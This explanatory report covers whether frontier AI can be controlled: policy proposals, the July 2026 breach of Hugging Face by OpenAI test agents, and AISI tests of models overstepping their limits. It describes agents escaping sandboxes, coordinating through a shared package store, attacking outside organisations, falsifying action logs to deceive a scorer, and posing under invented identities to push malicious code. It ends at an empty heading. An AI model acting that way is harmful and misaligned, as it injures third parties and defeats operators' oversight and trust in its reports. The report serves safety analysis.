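# Can frontier AI be controlled? The evidence, and the proposals of ControlAI and others to restrain it

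## What controlling frontier AI means

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that companies build on them. A general-purpose model can write software, answer legal questions and plan a trip, whereas older AI systems each did a single job. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists three new leading models that American companies released between 9 and 17 November 2026: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The debate about controlling such models involves both engineers, who ask whether a model will stay within its limits, and legislators, who are concerned with whether companies will stay within theirs.

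### How developers make a frontier model

Nobody writes down the rules of a frontier model the way a programmer writes down the rules of a tax calculator. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes how they arise through training instead. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. When the model produces a wrong output from the data it receives, a training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make a better output more likely. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold whatever patterns helped produce better outputs.

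Developers build a frontier model in stages. They first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and code. In pre-training, they train the model on this data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge that isn't specialised for any particular task. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour through further training on chosen examples and through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards outputs it wants and penalises others. The rewards are based on human judgement or, in mathematics and coding, on a check of whether the answer is right. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps, called a chain of thought, improve results on hard problems, and overseers can read them.

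A model by itself only turns input into output. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software that gives it tools, such as a memory, a web browser or a place to run code, and feeds the result of each step back to the model so it can choose the next one. An agent asked to fix a faulty program will read the files, change them, run the tests, look at what failed and try again, without anyone approving each step.

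Developers control a model's behaviour only indirectly, through the data, rewards and tools they choose. When a model misbehaves, there is no faulty line of code to correct, so the developer has to train it further or restrict it from outside. A reward is also only a stand-in for what the developer wants. If a company rewards a coding agent whenever every test passes, the agent can earn the reward by repairing the fault or by deleting the test that fails. Training will strengthen either habit unless someone has thought to check for the deletion. Testing the finished model is of limited help, because Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, and researchers still understand their inner workings poorly.

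### What the systems can do in late 2026

AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that frontier models now solve complex, multi-step problems on their own and write some of their makers' internal code. In mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking, with a score of 65. In testing, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. OpenAI offers the model only to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

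The AI ability that matters most for control is the ability to do AI research. If AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, each improvement may speed up the next, which is called recursive self-improvement. As of September 2026, no AI systems improved themselves without human involvement (Singh, 2026, *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*), but AI was already assisting with research on a large scale. Anthropic announced that month that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, a figure that Campbell (2026) attributed to the company in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

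The one good outside study is by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between 12 August and 29 October. It estimated that by October the company was improving its models, on well-defined tasks, at nearly twice its pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but warned that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the details. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and very tentatively attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI. Staff still used the models mostly as assistants. In informal polls, some employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought, and a faster researcher does not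 make the whole company faster by the same factor.

The public cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to verify, but argued that the missing details would show other developers how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) adds that knowledge of the technology and its risks has come mainly from the companies. METR's estimate is therefore better than what the public usually has, but readers must take it largely on trust, and it covers only one company.

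Developers also decide for themselves when they have reached a warning threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is the point at which AI assistance doubles the pace of AI progress. On 10 November the company told prospective investors that it had met this threshold, based on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, and concluded with some doubt that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the two statements can both be true because one is about a model and the other about a trend. Such judgements still leave considerable room for disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's view that its mid-July models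 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Three questions about control

The word "control" covers three separate questions. Can developers control their current systems? Could anyone control a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds people in most fields? Can governments control the developers?

Suppose a coding agent in a sealed test environment tries to reach the open internet, a monitoring program raises an alarm, and an engineer ends the run. The developer has kept control of this system. But if the company then uses the agent to help build a successor that plans in ways the engineer cannot follow and can work out what sets off the alarm, the earlier success gives little reason to expect that the developer can control the successor. If government experts judged the successor too dangerous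 to develop further, the company could still continue unless a law empowered someone to stop the work, however well the original agent had been contained. Conversely, a state able to close every data centre on its territory would have control of the companies even if nobody had learned how to control a superintelligence.

The evidence on today's systems is mixed, partly because people use different standards. In the strict sense, loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. A House of Lords Library briefing from January 2026 distinguishes two kinds. In passive loss of control, people stop supervising properly because the system's decisions are too fast or opaque, or because competition pushes them to automate. In active loss of control, the system itself undermines supervision, for instance by hiding what it can do.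 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities for loss of control, but their evidence ends in December 2025. A later review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), still finds such scenarios only weakly plausible, and recommends that governments keep monitoring the abilities that would make them possible. Even so, frontier models carried out unauthorised cyberattacks in 2026, including the July breach in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. An agent can break out of a test without permanently escaping its operators' control, so someone can accept that these attacks happened and still doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe.

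There is no direct evidence about superintelligence because no such system exists, but we can assess whether anyone has a method ready for controlling one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that his company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%. Singh quotes both. These are opinions, and the 10% is not based on an experiment, but they come from people whose employers would gain from the opposite view. Anthropic's chief executive is more hopeful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea of a fixed probability of disaster and argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully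 developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or obliged to hold it back. This is compatible with Hubinger's admission, as the two differ more over what to expect from the coming years of research than over what anyone knows how to do now.

In late 2026, American federal policy relied on a voluntary accord that six technology chiefs had signed with President Trump in September. Britain had no AI-specific legislation at the time of the House of Lords Library briefing.

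### Means of controlling a system

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including what their instructions leave unsaid. A coding agent told to make all tests pass is misaligned if it deletes a failing test, even though it has followed the instruction literally. Some researchers call the problem "superalignment" when the system is more capable than its supervisors, who may then be unable to tell good work from bad.

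The other methods are meant to work even if alignment fails. Containment sets technical limits on what a system can reach, for example by keeping it in an isolated test environment or denying it internet access and passwords. But an agent that can reach nothing can do little useful work. Monitoring means watching what a system does, and chain-of-thought monitoring also searches the model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. People cannot read everything that thousands of agents produce, so Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, studies an arrangement in which AI monitors flag suspicious behaviour and humans audit what they flag. The institute has a control team for this work and a separate alignment team. Chain-of-thought monitoring depends on reasoning that people can follow, and Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which campaigns for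 compulsory audits, told AP that it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do.

Shutdown is the last resort. It is mostly easy when a model runs on its developer's own machines, but it becomes hard if the system has copied itself elsewhere or if so much depends on it that nobody dares to switch it off.

Developers combine these methods so that one catches what another misses. Bengio and colleagues call this defence-in-depth and consider it more robust than any single safeguard. The argument is strongest when safeguards fail for unrelated reasons. A system that can deceive its monitors may well also be able to find a flaw in its container, in which case the two layers protect less than they would if they failed independently.

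### Means of controlling the companies

The mildest policy is a voluntary commitment, which a company can abandon without breaking the law. Examples are the September accord and the safety frameworks that 12 companies published or updated in 2025. Disclosure rules are the next mildest. They require a developer to publish its safety plans or report serious incidents, but don't restrict what it builds. In a third-party audit, an outside body checks whether the developer follows its own rules, but that body need not have the power to forbid a release.

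Licensing shifts the burden to the developer, which needs official approval before it trains or releases a covered model. Amodei's proposals of 30 November fall just short of this. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. The developer would not need a licence and could proceed unless a regulator stepped in.

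A pause halts a defined class of AI development until a stated condition is met. The campaign group Irreplaceable wants all frontier development to stop, and its director argues that this would give Congress time to write good laws. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A ban has no condition that ends it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. A ban lasts the longest of these measures but doesn't always cover the most. One that covers only superintelligence could leave every current product on sale, while a pause on all frontier work would stop development of models due next month.

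ControlAI, which Andrea Miotti founded and leads, is a non-profit that campaigns in Britain and the United States against the risk of human extinction from AI. It drafts bills, briefs lawmakers and runs publicity campaigns. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, it describes its mission as averting the extinction risks of superintelligence. It believes that this requires an international ban on developing superintelligence.

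Any such prohibition needs a definition of superintelligence, and current definitions differ. ControlAI's website describes superintelligence as systems "more intelligent than all of humanity combined". The House of Lords Library defines it as a hypothetical AI that could outcompete humans in all cognitive tasks. A system that beat the best specialist in every field, but fell short of what all the specialists achieve together, would meet the Library's definition but not ControlAI's. An official deciding whether a planned training run is lawful would also need something to measure before the system exists, and neither definition provides that.

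## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that people upload and download. On 8 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing began to get out of their test environment and onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they took over parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's live service. Two detailed reports appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical account of the incident and its response. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents did and what they wrote in their chains of thought. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both independent research organisations.

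The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 agent transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact their text, but they say it made no undisclosed redactions that were important to their conclusions. A bigger weakness is that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse transcripts that were too long for people to read. They caught it making errors, so their counts are approximate.

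### What OpenAI asked the agents to do

OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to decide what safeguards the models needed. In each task, an agent receives a program with a specified security flaw and must use that flaw to break in and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions made clear that no other route would count. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not publish the prompt, so outsiders cannot check the exact wording.

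Some of the tasks have no solution. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to persist with hard work and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

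OpenAI relaxed several safeguards to measure the most the models could do. It ran the agents without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in its products, and without "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. It replaced the products' standing instructions, which encourage a model to stay within bounds, with a shorter generic version, and gave some agents far more room to reason than any customer gets. OpenAI did have chain-of-thought monitoring at the time, but used it mainly on internal coding work, so the monitoring did not catch what these agents were planning.

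The remaining safeguard was containment. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed environment without direct access to the internet. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal store of software packages. Many agents shared this store, and it did not keep their activity separate, so one agent could see traces of what another had fetched and could leave text for it to find.

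### Two months of warnings

The trouble started in training, well before the July test. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it could not open, because OpenAI had blocked its internet access. It tried and failed to get online by attacking the package store. Four days later an agent that needed a missing protein file left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and wrote their own, and the store became a message board. By 26 May agents had used the store to reach the internet. Around this time an OpenAI team noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access.

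On 27 June a security tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package store as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' traffic knocked the store offline, and the staff who investigated found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, closed the flaw the agents had used and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The managers responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

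Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these episodes as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. That seems fair for the alert of 27 June. In July, OpenAI responded more quickly and seriously, but it treated the problem as one faulty piece of software. Agents reached the internet again less than two days after the rebuilt store came online.

### How the attack grew

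OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July test. On the evening of 8 July, one of them concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help in the rebuilt store. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the store as a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. A few acted as coordinators, and one sent hundreds of assignments.

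The agents discovered almost at once how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything, and they could have submitted these flags for full marks. However, they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected an automated scorer to check whether they had obtained each flag honestly. Although OpenAI had not set up any such check, the agents spent the next few days trying to get round the check they expected by swapping the target programs for easier ones, falsifying records of their own actions and finding out how the scorer worked.

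The agents' search for information about the scorer led them to Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and posted them to the board. The next morning it found a way to make a Hugging Face server return private data, including some of the company's own credentials. Hundreds of agents stopped their other work to help. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had already been active on the board for some hours, and over 90% of them took part.

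The agents went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's system to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, took credentials and copied four private code repositories. They also used a stranger's leaked account on another service to store material, and broke into an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* reports that the only customer-facing data involved was five datasets containing solutions to ExploitGym and a similar test. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models.

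Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, simultaneously stopped running. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. Its system for sorting security alerts, which uses a language model, connected several weak signals that together revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that its staff then used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first tried commercial models, but the safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff then switched to an openly available model on their own machines. By then they knew that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose they were.

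On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, one of OpenAI's security tools raised an alert because agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Staff began to shut down the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that Hugging Face had already cancelled credentials from that set during its own response to the attack. OpenAI's server name also appeared in Hugging Face's evidence. OpenAI told the public about the incident on 21 July.

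OpenAI identified its own agents as the source nine days after they ran the first commands on Hugging Face's machines, and four days after Hugging Face announced the breach. OpenAI's monitoring never detected the attack. The alert that led to the discovery concerned later activity on OpenAI's own systems. The company estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for.

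### Poor isolation or bad training?

People who have studied the breach disagree about how much of the problem ordinary security work could fix. Some argue that OpenAI ran a dangerous test in an insecure container and had nobody ready to stop it. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises this view, including OpenAI's gaps in monitoring and governance. Others argue that OpenAI's training had taught the models to pursue a passing score even at other people's expense, so better isolation would prevent some of the damage but also hide the behaviour that caused it.

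A good deal of evidence supports the security explanation. A single shared service gave supposedly separate agents a way to communicate and a way out. Staff knew about the message board two weeks before the attack and could have ended the run. OpenAI's later experiments suggest that the missing safeguards mattered. Restoring the instructions and software that surround its models in normal products could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the July runs that OpenAI checked. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe. Still, if changing the instructions can reduce the behaviour this much, it is hard to argue that the models would have attacked regardless of what they were told.

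But a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when agents share their discoveries. As a rough illustration, it would reduce 700 attackers to seven. In July a single agent found both the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others used what it found.

The best evidence for the training explanation comes from OpenAI's review of how it had trained the research model. In one task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It broke into the environment that held the original and copied it. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no function for this. The agent gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time directly. Training rewarded the agent in both cases, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI also found that this sort of probing became more common during one training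 run, and that agents increasingly shared things with each other that they were not supposed to.

The incidents in May support the same conclusion. Those agents were working on a spreadsheet and a protein file, so nobody had asked them to hack anything. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model used material the earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator control of the package store. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI had said Astra, its next flagship, was not involved. OpenAI's August report still distinguishes the 19 July model from Astra, but adds that the two belong to the same family. Their post-training differed, so the model's behaviour is weak evidence about Astra, but it makes it harder to blame everything on one peculiar research model.

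The transcripts show that some agents knew Hugging Face was not part of the test, although an early article in Fortune (2026) reported that the models did not know they were hacking. This matters because an agent that had made that mistake would need clearer instructions more than different training. One agent wrote that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to join because the activity was malicious. They also found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

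### What the agents were after

Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), explains the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the test after the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host its solutions. OpenAI's report gives much the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues disagree, saying that the agents could already produce the answer to any task and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer.

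To check this, the researchers had AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. When the AI had to choose a main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers did not have time to inspect these classifications carefully, and they acknowledge that the two motives are often hard to tell apart. The finding is probably right about the majority, but stealing answers was clearly a motive too.

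The difference affects which fix would work. If the agents only wanted answers, OpenAI could remove much of the temptation by keeping answers off the internet. But an agent that wants its cheating to pass inspection has a reason to attack anything connected with the inspection, including its own logs. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts expressed interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and around 7% falsified small parts of it. In the cases the researchers saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, and the researchers found very little reasoning about how to deceive people. This is somewhat reassuring, but an agent that falsifies a log to fool a scorer also misleads anyone who relies on that log.

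METR's finding on motive therefore favours the training explanation, but "pursuit of a score" does not describe everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task because the results might help the others. One coordinator told an agent that its sacrifice would save hundreds. An agent that cared only about its own score would have refused. OpenAI had trained its models to work together when it gave them a tool for doing so, and it believes this habit spread to situations where it had given them none. Wijk and colleagues could not test this idea because they had agreed with OpenAI to leave the effects of training out of the investigation.

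OpenAI accepts parts of both explanations. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks, and the company's plans include changes to training as well as tighter isolation. It also describes the incident as an outlier that required impossible tasks, great persistence and messages between agents to coincide. The underlying behaviour may be less unusual than that suggests. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies.

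On balance, the security failures explain why the agents reached Hugging Face, but not why so many were trying to get out. If OpenAI had sealed the package store properly in April, Hugging Face would not have been harmed. But OpenAI would still have had a model that attacked whatever stood in its way when given an impossible task, and might not have found out until someone gave that model wider access.

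### Other breaches in 2026

Anthropic faced a similar dispute in the same month. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that three Claude models had broken into three real organisations during tests that Anthropic had set up incorrectly. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The table compares this case with the Hugging Face breach and two related incidents that OpenAI disclosed.

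| Incident | Date in 2026 | Cause stated | Harm | Delay before disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, along with weak isolation | Code run on 41 servers; credentials and four private code repositories taken | Hugging Face disclosed the breach 3 days after it ended; OpenAI admitted its role after 8 days |
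| OpenAI's agents and leaked Hugging Face accounts | 26 May | Agents in a separate research run were looking for a file | Unauthorised use of accounts whose credentials were already public | Up to 3 months |
| OpenAI's agents and OpenAI's own infrastructure | 19 July | Agents exploited weaknesses in the research environment during hacking tests | Access to 956 stored passwords and other secrets | Up to 17 days |
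| Anthropic's models and three organisations | From April | Misconfigured tests | Three organisations breached; malicious package run on 15 systems | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |

"Misconfigured" explains how real organisations came within reach of Anthropic's models. Whether it fully explains what happened depends on what evidence the models had that their targets were real. A model that attacks a real company because its instructions present the company as part of an exercise has made an understandable mistake. If it has good evidence that the company is real and continues anyway, correcting the test settings won't be enough.

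The delays are hard to compare because a company can only disclose what it has noticed, but they show how much outsiders depend on someone noticing. Hugging Face announced a breach of its own systems within days, but OpenAI gave no comparable warning in its public reports until August to the users whose leaked accounts its agents had used in May.

### From a test to ordinary use

The breach is good evidence of the agents' abilities. They found new flaws in software, combined them with leaked credentials and overcame the defences of a working company. Turning off the safeguards did not give them these skills, so a model in ordinary use could apply the same skills if its safeguards failed or someone removed them.

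The breach is much weaker evidence about how often such a thing would happen. The agents were working on hacking tasks, many of them impossible, and some could continue for days. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had more room to reason, and that 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the 22% that no model had solved. A customer who asks for help with a spreadsheet creates few of these conditions. But customers sometimes set impossible tasks without realising it, as OpenAI did in May, and companies want agents that can work for longer without supervision.

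The published figures also can't be used to calculate a rate. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, of which 1,200 were on the message board, but the transcripts it gave Wijk and colleagues came from searches for signs of the intrusion or of contact with the board. We can infer little about what the agents that never found the board would have done there. Only a small share of the attackers ran on the public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but we can't tell whether it is safer without knowing how many agents ran on each model.

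OpenAI's staff routinely ran unreleased models without the full set of product safeguards. The research model was never going to be released to customers, but it still harmed another company. An assurance limited to released products would not have covered it. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model on 25 July and locked it away. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevents outside researchers from rerunning the test with one condition changed at a time. They would have to try to reproduce the behaviour in other models, with the product safeguards on and tasks unrelated to hacking.

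## Tests of whether models stay within their limits

A test can measure how often a model exceeds its limits, which the July breach does not show. The tester decides in advance what the model may access or change, gives it the same task many times, and counts the runs in which it exceeds those limits.

Many tests of frontier models measure only ability. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports on one such test, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in late 2026 with the internet off. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through a simulated company network in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The test measured how well the models attack an assigned target, but not whether they would leave other targets alone.

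### The British runs of July 2026

AISI got some of its best evidence on whether models stay within their limits by accident. In July it ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an old simulated network with a new one. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, a security alert led staff to review the records, and they found that in 10 of the runs an agent had acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. They counted 19 such actions.

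In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no real-world harm from any of the runs, but admits that several came close to causing harm, and that preventing it depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

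AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as OpenAI had in its own July test, and had left the internet on so that agents could download tools. Nothing monitored the runs as they happened. No agent escaped the sandbox or tried to. OpenAI adds that the instructions named the networks agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but did not explain how they were allowed to use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. This can't fully explain the overstepping, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed.

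| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of these actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. Some runs also affected others, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used. Turning the counts into failure rates, 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for Sol, would therefore be misleading. AISI does not claim to know how often models would take such actions elsewhere, or exactly when the agents understood they were dealing with real people.

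### The September test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI then built a test to see whether models would repeat this behaviour. It put the agent in a simulation of a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Other language models generated the results of the agent's actions. AISI again switched off the cyber classifiers. It counted the runs in which the agent completed a supply-chain attack, which means planting harmful code in outside software that other people install.

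Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the results. GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and a pre-release version of Astra did so in 29.2%.

Clearer instructions cut the rate at which Astra went after outside targets about thirtyfold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document that accompanied the release on 3 September, gives an earlier set of AISI's results. Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more clearly ruled it out. Those two cases are harder to excuse, since vague instructions can't explain them. AISI published the 29.2% figure more than three weeks later, after further experiments, so it may not measure the same thing as the 12%.

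In a subset of runs that were more likely to go wrong, Astra always considered in its chain of thought what was in scope. It often asked for permission before acting, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. Asking makes an agent easier to supervise if a person is there to answer, but here an automatic reply told Astra to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated.

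### Why OpenAI's tests give the opposite ranking

OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol, and its own tests support this. In one test, OpenAI gave agents the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that they had no permission to attack. Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden system in more than half of the runs, and Astra did so in none. The table lists this test and several others from OpenAI alongside AISI's.

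| Test | Safeguards | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: completes a simulated supply-chain attack | Cyber classifiers off | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: attacks a forbidden system during very hard hacking tasks | Cyber safeguards off | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI: tries to get round a second model that has refused an action | Wider product safeguards off | 5% | 0% |
| OpenAI: works around a warning or access restriction | Wider product safeguards off | 64% | 19% |
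| OpenAI: causes an unintended outcome in office software | Usual rules on asking for confirmation in place | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI: receives a serious misbehaviour flag in simulated internal coding work | Normal product software in place | 0.135% | 0.063% |

One reason for the conflict is that AISI's main figure counts only completed attacks. A model that tries to attack and fails scores the same as one that never tries, so a more skilful model will score worse even if it is no more willing to attack. Skill is probably not the full explanation, because AISI also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned activities in general more often than the older models.

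The situations also differed, since OpenAI's forbidden system was part of the test environment, whereas AISI's agents could reach what looked like the outside world. OpenAI built its test after the Hugging Face breach. It says it did not train Astra on that test, but its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra is probably more restrained than Sol in most ordinary work and less restrained in at least one dangerous setting, so calling either model "better aligned" overall would be misleading.

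### How much a clean record proves

OpenAI warns that finding no failures in its tests does not prove that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere. Even if a test is realistic, a model that passes every trial may still fail sometimes, and arithmetic shows how high its failure rate could be.

If a model oversteps with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that all *n* runs pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. It is very close to 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. The true failure rate could therefore still be about 3% after 100 clean runs, or 0.3% after 1,000. It may be much lower, or zero, but the runs alone can't show that.

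In AISI's July test, the five models that took no unsanctioned actions averaged about nine runs each. The shortcut is inaccurate for so few runs, but the full formula gives an upper limit of 28%. Any of these models could therefore take unsanctioned actions in more than a quarter of such runs, even though it took none in the test.

Small failure rates matter because companies run many agents. If a model has passed 1,000 test runs but actually fails 0.3% of the time, we should expect three or four of every 1,200 copies to overstep, with a 97% chance that at least one does. About 1,200 agents used the message board in July. As happened then, one can be enough if it shares what it has found with the others.

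OpenAI's simulation of its own staff's coding work is much larger. It replayed 54,218 tasks and flagged Astra 34 times for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. That is about 630 flags per million tasks. OpenAI found no case in which the behaviour seemed part of a wider misaligned plan, which by the rule of three puts the rate of such cases below about 1 in 18,000. This is a far stronger result than a hundred clean runs, but it applies only to the kind of work OpenAI's staff do, as judged by OpenAI's monitor.

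The rule also assumes that runs are independent, and AISI's July runs show how that assumption can fail when agents leave things for each other. The rule doesn't cover changes to the task either. Astra's failure rate rose from 0.4% to 12% when AISI left out a restriction on the internet, so however many clean runs AISI had recorded with the restriction, they would have been a poor guide to the failure rate without it.

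### Models that recognise a test

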